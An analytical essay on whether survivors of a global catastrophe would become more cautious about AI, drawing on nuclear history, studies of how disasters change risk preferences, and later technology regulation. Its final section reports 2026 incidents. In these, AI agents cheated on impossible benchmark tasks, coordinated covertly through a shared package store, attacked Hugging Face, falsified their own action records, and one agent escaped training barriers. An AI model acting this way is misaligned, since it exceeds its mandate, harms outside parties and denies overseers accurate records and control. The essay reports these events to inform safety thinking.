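Japan's restraint about weapons also required little sacrifice at first. Occupation troops had sunk its research cyclotrons in Tokyo Bay and other waters in 1945, and the country could not have built a bomb when its scientists promised not to. Later, an American nuclear guarantee protected it. The renewed pledges of 1967 and 2017 are better evidence of sincere caution than the first, because by then researchers were turning down money.

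The Soviet Union is the more worrying comparison, because its leaders had seen mass death and concluded that they must never be weak again. The country had lost about 27 million people in the war, around one in seven, but it still had an army, an industrial base and capable physicists. That made it a surviving actor by the definition used here, unlike occupied Japan. Two weeks after Hiroshima, its leaders put the bomb project under a special committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, the chief of the secret police. The programme exposed its workers to dangerous radiation and dumped waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their water.

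Joseph Stalin's government had been brutal before the war, so we can't attribute all of this to it. Britain is a useful comparison because it was a democracy that had been bombed and nearly bankrupted. Its ministers also chose to build the bomb, though with far more regard for safety than Beria showed. The war's main victims generally developed nuclear weapons if they were free to do so. Japan and Germany, the clearest cases of restraint, had lost the war and had foreign soldiers on their territory.

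### Using the precedent

People often make the mistake of quoting the physicists' remorse as if it described the people in charge. Oppenheimer's 1947 remark that physicists had "known sin" appears in almost every account of the period, and it is good evidence about him and many of his colleagues. But over the next thirteen years the American stockpile grew from 13 weapons to more than 18,000. A forecaster who had read only the scientists' speeches and articles would have expected something like the opposite.

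Truman became more careful about using nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so pessimists would also be wrong to treat the arms race as proof that nobody in power learned anything. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. But Truman was still willing to build bigger bombs, and less than five years later he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Being cautious only about use would offer less protection with AI. A bomb in storage is fairly safe, but a misaligned AI system could do harm during development, before any leader had decided to use it.

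The precedent supports some predictions much more strongly than others. Some surviving AI researchers would very likely organise and call for restraint soon after a catastrophe, because many already hold that view. They might well win changes in domestic law in the first year or two, but only if something like ordinary politics still existed. The atomic scientists' victory in 1946 depended on committee hearings, a free press, a friendly senator and a president who could change his mind in public. A government ruling by decree would give AI researchers fewer chances to influence the law, and even under the good conditions of 1946, a spy scare badly damaged the atomic scientists' campaign.

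Restraint in the face of a rival is much less likely. Until the late 1950s, the scientists lost on every major question involving the Soviet Union, and by then both sides had enough weapons to destroy each other. Their technical arguments were often right, and their forecast of the arms race was excellent, but neither gave American officials a reason to trust Soviet ones. A catastrophe that left only one country able to build advanced AI would remove this obstacle, at least for a few years. If two hostile countries still had data centres, they would distrust each other as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1949, and people on both sides would be angrier than they were then.

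## How living through disaster changes a person's willingness to take risks

Economists have compared people who lived through an earthquake, flood or war with similar people who didn't, and their results conflict. Some found that survivors had become more cautious, and others found that survivors had become more willing to gamble. The history of the atomic bomb can't show how disaster changes a person's willingness to take risks, because nobody tested Truman or Oppenheimer before and after Hiroshima, and many of the physicists who campaigned for caution had been cautious already.

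### Measuring risk tolerance

Most of these researchers measured risk tolerance by asking people to choose between a sure sum of money and a lottery. In *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences*, Kıbrıs, Cesur and colleagues (2025) describe a typical game, which interviewers played with men in western Turkey in 2019. A bag held five red marbles and five blue ones. The player named a colour and drew a marble without looking. If the colours matched, he won 2,500 lira, which was then about $450, or slightly more than a month's minimum wage. Otherwise he won nothing. Instead of drawing, he could take a smaller sum for certain.

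Suppose the interviewer offers a sure 900 lira instead of a draw from the bag. The draw pays 2,500 lira half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1,250 lira on average. A man who takes the 900 is risk averse, because he gives up 350 lira on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing. The interviewer asks the same question ten times, raising the sure sum from 600 to 1,500 lira in steps of 100. Someone who cares only about the average keeps drawing until the offer reaches 1,300 lira, then takes the money. A man who still prefers the bag when the offer is 1,400 lira is risk-loving, because he gives up 150 lira on average for the chance of a bigger prize.

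Since the player knows the odds, the game should measure risk tolerance separately from hazard perception. If the minister in the power-grid example played it, her choices would show that she had become more willing to accept danger, but not that she now saw more danger. The Turkish interviewers also used a second bag, in which the mix of marble colours was secret. People are ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike gambles with unknown odds, if they accept a lower sure sum to avoid the second bag than to avoid the first. Decisions about advanced AI look more like the second bag, since nobody knows the odds.

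### Survivors who became more cautious

*Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters* (Cameron and Shah, 2013) describes a similar game, played in October 2008 by about 1,550 people in 120 villages of East Java, Indonesia. Each player picked one of six gambles. The safest always paid 10,000 rupiah, about a day's wage. The two riskiest paid 20,000 on average, and 17 percent of players chose one of them. People whose village had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points, or 41 percent, less likely to choose one of these two than people in other villages.

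None of these floods and earthquakes had killed anyone in the sample villages. Disasters in 2005, which had done far more damage, reduced the share of risk-takers by 16 percentage points, and this effect was still visible three years later. Disasters between 2000 and 2004 had no clear effect. Only about a tenth of the villages, roughly a dozen, reported a disaster between 2005 and 2008, so a few unusual villages could have influenced the result. But seismological records supported it, since people took more risk the farther they lived from the centres of recent earthquakes.

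Cameron and Shah attribute the caution to how survivors perceived danger. Survivors overestimated the chances that another disaster would strike within a year and that it would be severe. Someone who feels surrounded by danger may avoid adding any more. This is one of the more hopeful findings for people who expect survivors to be careful with AI, because the caution extended to a game with marbles that had nothing to do with floods.

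Violence had a similar effect in Kenya. Fighting after the disputed election of December 2007 interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young Kenyans. The economists Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier compared answers from before and after the fighting and found that risk aversion had risen sharply. According to the literature summary in *More than just a bad day?*, a paper on trauma and self-control in old age, people directly exposed to the conflict showed high risk aversion. The before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed in Kenya during those weeks, including lost income and fear of more fighting, which makes it harder to say what caused the shift. But a global catastrophe would also change all of these things at once.

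Living through a disaster in youth may make people more cautious for decades. Gavresi and Sintos (2025), in *Scarred by Nature*, linked survey answers to disaster records and found that people who had lived through a natural disaster between the ages of 18 and 25 were significantly more risk averse later in life. *More than just a bad day?* describes work by Kim and Lee, who found that the link between wartime violence and later risk aversion was strongest in people who had been four to eight years old during the war. But most of the people making the first decisions about AI after a catastrophe would have been well over 25 when it struck. If early adulthood is the period that matters, a catastrophe would most strongly affect conscripts, students and junior engineers, who might not be in charge for another 20 years.

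### Survivors who took more risks

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, so it is a better guide to a catastrophe than a flood with no deaths. Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas (2023), in *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, followed a representative sample of survivors and asked them to choose between pairs of hypothetical incomes that differed in risk. At first, people who had experienced the tsunami directly were more willing to choose risky incomes than those who had not. A year later the difference had disappeared, and it did not return during the five years of the study.

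In *Civil War, Natural Disaster and Risk Preferences* (2018), Nathan Kettlewell and colleagues also found that Sri Lankan twins who had experienced combat in the country's civil war were less risk averse, as were those exposed to the tsunami. Comparing twins removes the influence of family upbringing and much of the influence of genes, both of which affect people's taste for risk.

In Japan, the change lasted much longer. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) compared answers from the same people before and after the Great East Japan Earthquake of 2011. Men in places that shook harder became more risk tolerant and gambled more, and the effect was almost as large five years later. Women showed no such pattern.

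Surveys taken in Japan in 2008, 2012 and 2015 make this result more worrying. *The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* reports that anxiety about earthquakes rose after the disaster but had fallen almost to its earlier level by February 2015. The two studies asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that anyone became less afraid while remaining more willing to take risks. But this could happen, and it would leave a person less careful than before the disaster.

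### The Turkish conscripts

Most studies of disaster are hard to interpret because people partly choose where they live. A man who doesn't mind risk may buy a cheap house on a flood plain, and a researcher who meets him after a flood may wrongly conclude that the flood made him bold. The Turkish army drew lots to decide where soldiers served, which avoids this problem.

Between 1984 and 2011 Turkey drafted about 97 percent of its young men, most of them for 15 to 18 months. After basic training, a public lottery decided each man's base, within limits that depended on his branch, military trade and home province. About a quarter of the men, some 3.5 million, went to the south-east, where the army was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a separatist group. By 2020 the conflict had killed about 25,000 combatants. In 2019 interviewers questioned 5,024 former conscripts in peaceful western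 provinces and invited 2,502 of them to play the marble game.

In March 2025, Kıbrıs and colleagues replaced the analysis in *The Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Risk and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Kibris and Uler, 2023). The two versions use the same survey but measure exposure to conflict differently and emphasise different results. Some effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from the average.

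| | 2023 version | March 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of exposure | Number of combatants killed in a man's district while he served there | Whether he served in the 13 provinces of the official conflict zone |
| Effect of serving amid violence | 0.3 more draws from the bag, out of ten, per standard deviation of exposure | 5.5 points more likely to be risk-loving, 4.6 points less likely to be risk averse |
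| Effect of being wounded or seeing others hurt or killed | 0.8 fewer draws, and 10 points more likely to be extremely risk averse | No separate estimate in the main results |
| Response to unknown odds | Men with traumatic experiences avoided them more | Men more often treated known and unknown odds alike |
| Preferred explanation | People take more risk after a gain and less after a loss | A stronger sense of control over one's own life |

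The 2023 version could explain why other studies disagree. A conscript who spends a year in a dangerous place and comes home unhurt has, in a sense, won a gamble, while one who is wounded or watches a friend die has lost it. Kibris and Uler classed a man as extremely risk averse if he would take 900 lira or less instead of drawing. About 15 percent of the men had suffered or seen injuries or deaths. The effects of both kinds of experience seemed to persist, although the typical man had served about two decades earlier.

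However, the trauma finding doesn't appear in the abstract or conclusions of the 2025 version, and the evidence for it was always weaker than for the other findings. The lottery determined which men went to dangerous districts, but not which of them got shot. Kibris and Uler checked whether traits such as ethnicity and height predicted traumatic experiences, and found that they explained very little. A man's willingness to volunteer for a patrol might still have affected his chance of trauma. The trauma result is plausible, but it deserves less weight than the average effect of serving in the zone.

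That average effect is modest. Before any adjustment, 47 percent of the men who had served in the conflict zone were risk-loving, compared with 43 percent of those who had served elsewhere. The fall in risk aversion is distinguishable from chance only after Kıbrıs and colleagues adjust for the lottery's rules and other differences between the men. The direction of the effect still matters, because serving in the zone raised a man's chance of direct involvement in combat by about 40 percentage points, yet made men more willing to take risks on average.

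The men hadn't become reckless in general. Compared with other conscripts, those who had served in the zone were slightly more patient about money and 3.6 points more likely to have tried to start a business, though that estimate is uncertain. They were no more likely to smoke, drink daily or be overweight. Kıbrıs and colleagues also found no increase in depression, but they found a stronger sense of agency, which combines social confidence with a feeling of being in charge of one's own life. Patience would help an official making decisions about AI, because safety work takes time. But a stronger sense of control might not help, since the main fear about misalignment is that people will believe they control a system when they don't.

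These men went home to towns the war had never reached. The researchers wanted this because it let them study the effects of personal experience separately from those of ruined economies and continuing danger. After a global catastrophe, nobody would have an undamaged home town, so the Turkish results cover only part of what survivors would go through.

### Hostility after war

Conflict changed the conscripts' politics more clearly than their willingness to gamble. Kibris and Cesur (2022), in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, divided the men exposed to fighting into three groups by its intensity. The group that served where fighting was heaviest scored 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of animosity than men with no exposure, roughly enough to move a man from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

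The index combines five attitudes. Men scored higher if they opposed a peaceful settlement with the PKK, favoured more military operations, felt distant from ethnic minorities, did not want them as neighbours, or accepted even the harshest measures against "traitors". The shift was just as visible among men who had left the army at least 20 years earlier. They had also moved to the political right by a similar amount. Kibris and Cesur found no compensating rise in how often men voted or joined parties, charities and clubs.

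A donation experiment supported the same conclusion. Kibris, Pickard and Uler (2024), in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, gave some of the men money and asked how much they would give to a needy family. Veterans of the conflict zone gave less when the family belonged to the other side's ethnic group. Those who had seen direct combat gave substantially less to such families and more to families from their own group. Conflict veterans also showed more aggressive and authoritarian attitudes.

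Hostility toward a wartime enemy complicates any prediction based on risk tolerance alone. A veteran who hates gambling with money may think that trusting an enemy to keep a treaty is the bigger risk. If someone asks him to delay an AI system while negotiators talk to the other side, his caution could lead him to refuse. A pandemic with no human culprit might not produce this hostility, although people have often found someone to blame for a disease.

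### Leaders who came close to disaster

Presidents and generals differ from farmers and conscripts in many ways, and nobody has run experiments on risk-taking with a representative sample of them. But the political scientist Michael Cohen has studied how leaders behave in nuclear crises. In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), he argues that leaders of countries with new nuclear arsenals often push their rivals hard at first because they expect the weapons to protect them, and become more careful once they have personally feared that nuclear war was about to begin.

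Cohen's main example is Khrushchev, who threatened the Western position in Berlin from 1958 and sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. After the Cuban crisis he dropped the pressure on Berlin, and within a year he signed the test ban treaty. Cohen sees a similar change in Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan, who was army chief during an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999 and became more restrained after a long military stand-off with India in 2001 and 2002.

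Unlike the field experiments, Cohen's argument gives optimists evidence about people with real power over a dangerous technology. It also suggests that leaders can learn from a disaster that didn't happen. But two leaders are a small sample, and both had other reasons to change course. Khrushchev, for example, had just discovered that the United States would not tolerate missiles in Cuba, so he may have given up a failed policy out of calculation rather than fear.

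The Soviet government drew a second lesson from Cuba. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because they thought him erratic, and the leaders who followed oversaw a huge expansion of the missile force. So even if fear had made Khrushchev more careful, it didn't restrain his successors. Like Truman's caution after Hiroshima, Khrushchev's did not stop his country from building more weapons.

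The statistical evidence is better for company leaders. In *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2017), Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau compared how many people natural disasters had killed where American chief executives grew up with how those executives ran their companies. Executives who had lived near fatal disasters without seeing the worst consequences ran their firms more aggressively, with more debt and more acquisitions. Those from places that had suffered extreme disasters were more conservative.

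This is close to the pattern that Kibris and Uler reported for conscripts, and political scientists have described a similar one among heads of state who served in the military but never saw combat. These similar findings make the idea more credible, but boards choose chief executives partly for their boldness, and a disaster at age ten may affect a person differently from one at 55.

If the pattern holds for adults in government, the willingness of leaders to take risks after a catastrophe would depend largely on how badly it hurt them. A pandemic would hurt nearly all of them. If it killed one person in ten at random, an official with 20 close relatives and friends would have only about a 12 percent chance of losing none of them (0.9 to the 20th power). A nuclear war would affect officials less evenly. Some would lose almost everyone they knew, while others would survive in a bunker with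 their families and staff. Those who sheltered in bunkers would resemble the conscripts who came home unhurt, and they would probably be in a better position to govern.

### Why the results disagree

Severity explains only some of the conflict between studies. According to the 2023 Turkish account, mild exposure should make people bolder and severe exposure should make them more cautious. But people became more cautious after the Indonesian floods, which killed nobody in the sample villages. The tsunami's effect in Thailand does fit the account. *More than just a bad day?* cites work by Cassar and colleagues, who found that survivors there were more risk averse, more impatient and more inclined to help others. In Indonesia and Sri Lanka, however, the same tsunami seems to have been followed by more risk-taking.

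Material loss may also make survivors more willing to take risks. After the Brisbane floods of 2011, homeowners could choose between a sure $10 and a scratch card with a tiny chance of winning $500,000. Savage, Page and Torgler (2012), in *Variation in risk seeking behavior in a natural experiment on large losses*, found that flood victims whose homes had lost a lot of value were 50 percent more likely to take the card. This fits prospect theory, which predicts that people will gamble to escape a loss. The stakes were trivial next to a flooded house, but the card offered a small hope of getting everything back. A government in ruins might see a powerful AI system the same way.

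The effect of a disaster on risk-taking also depends on how much time has passed. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* reports that people who fled Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were more risk tolerant soon after the storm but moderately more risk averse a year later. After the 2006 earthquake near Yogyakarta, Indonesia, Thamarapani and Rockmore (2020), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, found strong effects at one year that differed between men and women and were gone within eight years. They point to the importance of recovery efforts. A region that receives money and builders from the rest of its country may recover faster than a world in which every country needs help, so the effects of a global catastrophe might last longer than those of an earthquake.

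Sex differences may explain more of the disagreement between these studies than culture does. Women were over-represented in Cameron and Shah's Indonesian sample because they were more often at home when the researchers visited. The Japanese effect appeared only in men, and all the Turkish players were men. Nobody has shown that sex differences account for the conflicting results, but the possibility matters here because men hold most senior posts in armed forces and AI companies. Culture may also play a part. Gavresi and Sintos found that people's social connections altered the effect of early disasters, so a close-knit village might respond differently from a city where few people know each other. But the studies differ in so many other ways that it is hard to attribute any particular result to culture.

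### From money to dangerous technology

A person can become very careful about one danger without becoming more careful about gambling. After COVID-19, researchers gave a task to people from Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, and to people from the rest of China. Participants collected up to 100 boxes for money, knowing that one of them hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase in social distancing* reports no difference between the two groups in this task or in how they described their own attitudes to risk. But the people from Hubei kept a greater distance from others, and this habit lasted, so a test of gambling alone would have missed the main thing they had learned.

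Lottery choices can also make people seem more reckless than they are in daily life. The Turkish veterans took more risk in the marble game but did not take more risk with cigarettes or alcohol. Lottery choices are loosely connected to behavior outside the game, and Cameron and Shah found that risk-averse villagers were less likely to start businesses or change jobs. The connection is even looser for a minister who approves an AI system, because most of the people harmed by a failure would have had no part in the decision. A player in the marble game risked only his own winnings and could not end up poorer than he started.

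Most of the shifts were also small compared with the differences between people. In the Turkish sample, 53 percent of men were risk averse and 44 percent were risk-loving, and serving in a war zone moved about one man in twenty from one group towards the other. Replacing a cautious minister with a bold one could easily matter more than the catastrophe's effect on either of them. A global catastrophe would be far worse than the Turkish conflict and might change individuals far more, but these studies alone are not a good basis for predicting the direction of that change.

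Forecasters should therefore start by assuming that a catastrophe would leave the average official's risk tolerance roughly unchanged, with wide uncertainty in both directions. They could reasonably expect more caution from officials who had suffered badly and less from those who had come through unharmed. Hazard perception is a more promising source of caution, because disasters can greatly change people's beliefs about danger. The Indonesian villagers, for example, had exaggerated fears of another flood or earthquake. Such fears would make officials careful with AI only if they came to see AI as dangerous too.

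## Whether fear of one danger makes people cautious about AI

A health minister who governed through a severe pandemic may fear viruses for the rest of her life and still welcome an AI system that might design vaccines, because she would see AI as part of the recovery rather than another danger.

### Memory, mood and attention

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in American communities rose by about 9 percent in the year after a flood, then fell back to their old level within nine years. Remembering a flood gives people a reason to insure against another one, but it has no obvious bearing on how they view AI. In his essay for GiveWell, Beckstead likewise expected the lessons of a catastrophe to be specific to the kind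 of danger people had experienced.

A bad mood can make people more worried about dangers unrelated to its cause. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a newspaper-style story about one person's death, then to estimate how many Americans died each year from various causes. The story raised their estimates for all the causes, about as much for unrelated dangers as for similar ones. If the grief and dread after a nuclear war affect people the same way, survivors would take every danger more seriously, including AI. But a sad story changes a reader's mood only briefly, and nobody knows whether years of fear have the same effect.

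Caution also depends on whether people feel afraid or angry. In late 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment with 973 Americans, prompting some to feel afraid about the September 11 attacks and others to feel angry. The frightened people gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions, while the angry people gave lower estimates and planned fewer. A pandemic with no culprit would mostly frighten people, but a nuclear war would also make them angry, as the Turkish veterans' lasting hostility to their old enemy suggests. That anger could offset some of the caution.

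Limited attention is a further obstacle. The psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so a new worry pushes out old ones. Researchers tested this during COVID-19, mostly by asking whether people had stopped worrying about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, and found little sign that their concern had fallen. The respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

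Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, found that as people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. This difference between worry and attention may explain the confusion about whether one fear displaces another. The published version, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, therefore treats them as two separate pools. By contrast, a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) found that tweets about climate change became less negative, with less fear and anger, as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Tweets are a poor measure of private worry, however, since a frightened person may be tweeting about something else.

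If Sisco and colleagues are right, a catastrophe would leave officials less time to act on their fear of AI, without reducing the fear itself. A cabinet trying to feed its cities may never discuss AI safety, and whoever already runs the AI systems would then continue without supervision. COVID-19 was mild enough for people to answer surveys from home, and a disaster that killed a tenth of the population could crowd out other concerns far more.

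### Reactor accidents and how long the lessons lasted

Disasters often change the rules in their own field. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The accident killed nobody directly. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which blamed a widespread belief that the plants were already safe enough. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required better operator training and evacuation plans for the ten miles around each plant.

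More unusually, the companies themselves founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident. The institute, which still exists, sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant. The companies accepted this because another accident at any company's reactor might close all of them. Emergency shutdowns, a rough sign of how smoothly plants run, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

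In response to the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986, governments had agreed on two treaties by September, one requiring a country to report a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours and the other covering emergency help. Nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a worldwide inspection body in 1989. Soviet engineers altered the other reactors of the same design to make them easier to control, and several of those reactors are still running in Russia.

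Bans did not last as well as inspections. Ukraine, where Chernobyl stands, is the most useful case because its people suffered from the accident and then from an economic collapse. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 and voted the next year to close the Chernobyl plant by 1993. In October 1993, with the country severely short of energy, parliament lifted the ban and kept the plant open. The last Chernobyl reactor shut down in December 2000, after Western governments had promised money. If Ukrainians could not give up nuclear power even after Chernobyl, survivors of a nuclear war would find it still harder to give up AI, which had done them no harm.

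American caution has also weakened, although it took much longer. In September 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and a companion order cited the electricity needs of AI data centres.

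### The anthrax letters

American officials drew two conflicting lessons from the anthrax letters of 2001. In September and October, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. Congress responded by tightening control over dangerous pathogens, requiring laboratories to register and the FBI to check anyone who would handle the listed germs and toxins.

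Congress also greatly increased funding for the work it was restricting. Federal spending on biodefence research rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by the mid-2000s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 415 registered high-containment laboratories in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. It warned that no agency was responsible for knowing how many laboratories the country had or needed, and that the total risk of an accident grew with their number.

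The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the biodefence programme, and the government responded by giving many more people the kind of access to dangerous pathogens that Ivins had.

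A country that has just suffered a biological attack has good reason to want vaccines, and researchers cannot develop them without handling the pathogen. Survivors of an AI disaster could similarly conclude that only AI can defend them against AI, and they might be correct. Officials who reasoned this way would build more AI, under stricter rules, even though they feared it more than before.

### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

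COVID-19 killed many millions of people, and nobody has settled whether the virus came from an infected animal or from a laboratory accident during research in Wuhan. The possibility of an accident did not quickly bring strict rules on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a virus more infectious or more deadly. The United States had acted faster after some much smaller mishaps.

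In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that it might have exposed about 80 of its staff to live anthrax, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill. By October the White House had stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with special reviews, which examined only a handful of projects.

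The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, more than four years after COVID-19 began. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to replace it. He also cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work in China and some other countries, and paused federally funded work of this kind in the United States until new rules were ready. The replacement was due that September, but the White House missed the deadline, and laboratories entered 2026 without settled rules.

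During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments planned more laboratories, as they had after the 2001 anthrax letters. Researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 59 laboratories of the highest containment level in 2021 and 69 in 2023, including those under construction or planned. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 mainly covers surveillance, vaccines and sharing samples, and does little to restrict experiments.

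Agreement about who was at fault probably explains the difference better than the number of deaths does. In 2014 everybody agreed that the laboratories were at fault. After 2020 people's views of the laboratories often followed from party loyalty and feelings about China, so each proposed rule looked to them like an accusation. The emergency powers that governments took during the pandemic added to the mistrust. A catastrophe of disputed origin, such as a nuclear war in which AI may or may not have given a false warning, could stall rules on AI in the same way.

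### When distrust reached another technology

The clearest case of caution spreading to a new technology began with bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease. British ministers assured the public for years that infected cattle posed no danger to people, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably caused a new and fatal brain disorder in humans.

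Genetically modified American soybeans reached European ports in autumn 1996. Nobody had shown that they harmed anyone, but the officials who called them safe belonged to the same agencies that had vouched for beef before the mad cow scandal. Many Europeans no longer believed official assurances, which made them harder to reassure about an unrelated technology. European Union governments approved no new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. Campaigners, supermarkets and farmers who disliked American competition also contributed to this resistance.

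Beckstead's claim that lessons stay specific is therefore too strong, but conditions in Europe favoured the spread of caution from one product to the other. Both products were food, the same authorities regulated them, and shoppers gained almost nothing from the new soybeans. After a global catastrophe, caution would spread less readily to AI if AI offered a ruined country a great deal, as it might, or if the officials promoting it had no connection with those who had failed to prevent the disaster.

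Many Japanese people lost faith in scientific experts after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but this did not lead to strict rules on AI. In government surveys, the share of respondents who thought experts should decide the direction of scientific research fell from nearly 80 percent in 2009 to 45 percent after the accident. The AI law that Japan passed in 2025 relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no fines. Attitudes could have recovered in those fourteen years, so this doesn't prove that distrust had no effect on AI at first. But it suggests that any added caution would need to be written into law early.

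People can also come to distrust those who warn them, as the loss of confidence in vaccines after COVID-19 suggests. Survivors who decided that experts had lied to them might dismiss an AI researcher who asked for a delay as readily as they would a company that promised its system was safe.

Scientists, rather than the public, have sometimes carried the fear of nuclear weapons into other fields. Some of the biologists who debated the risks of gene-splicing in the 1970s were thinking of the atomic physicists, and AI researchers often invoke the same history. Some surviving scientists would draw the same comparison after a catastrophe. But if the catastrophe was a nuclear war or pandemic with no link to AI, past cases give little reason to expect more than a modest rise in officials' caution about AI, and a busy government could easily fail to act on that caution.

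### The agent break-ins of 2026

If AI caused the disaster, survivors wouldn't have to apply a lesson about one technology to another. The nearest evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. The incident was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but it shows how people who build AI respond when their own systems frighten them.

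Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit software flaws, intending to isolate them from one another. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat they discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

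Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed more interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than in stealing the answers. Agents joined in despite reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and investigators found small, successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they checked.

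OpenAI gave up training time and computing power in response to the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It had put stronger barriers around its research computers and extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it was monitoring. But OpenAI said the slowdown was also a response to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

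Within weeks, on 20 September, an agent in training got past the new barriers. It found a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any such frontier training run.

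In November, OpenAI described a more permanent system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains frontier models without internet access, and a central control can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work, and another before the public can. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the barriers to find gaps.

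So a frightening but harmless incident changed how OpenAI contains AI within about four months, but it did not persuade the company to stop building more capable systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, its main American rival, were both slowing some work but that "neither is stopping". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had resumed frontier training by October. In November, OpenAI said it needed strict controls partly because its research can involve very large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that worked together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. That is about eight times as many as used the message board in July.

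Containment also leaves the original problem in place. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on barriers and monitoring. The company clearly came to see more danger in the technology, but its willingness to keep developing something it could not fully control changed much less.

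### A delay that no incident caused

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a slower pace but rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that attributes the decision to a higher standard of safety rather than to any incident or credible suspicion of one.

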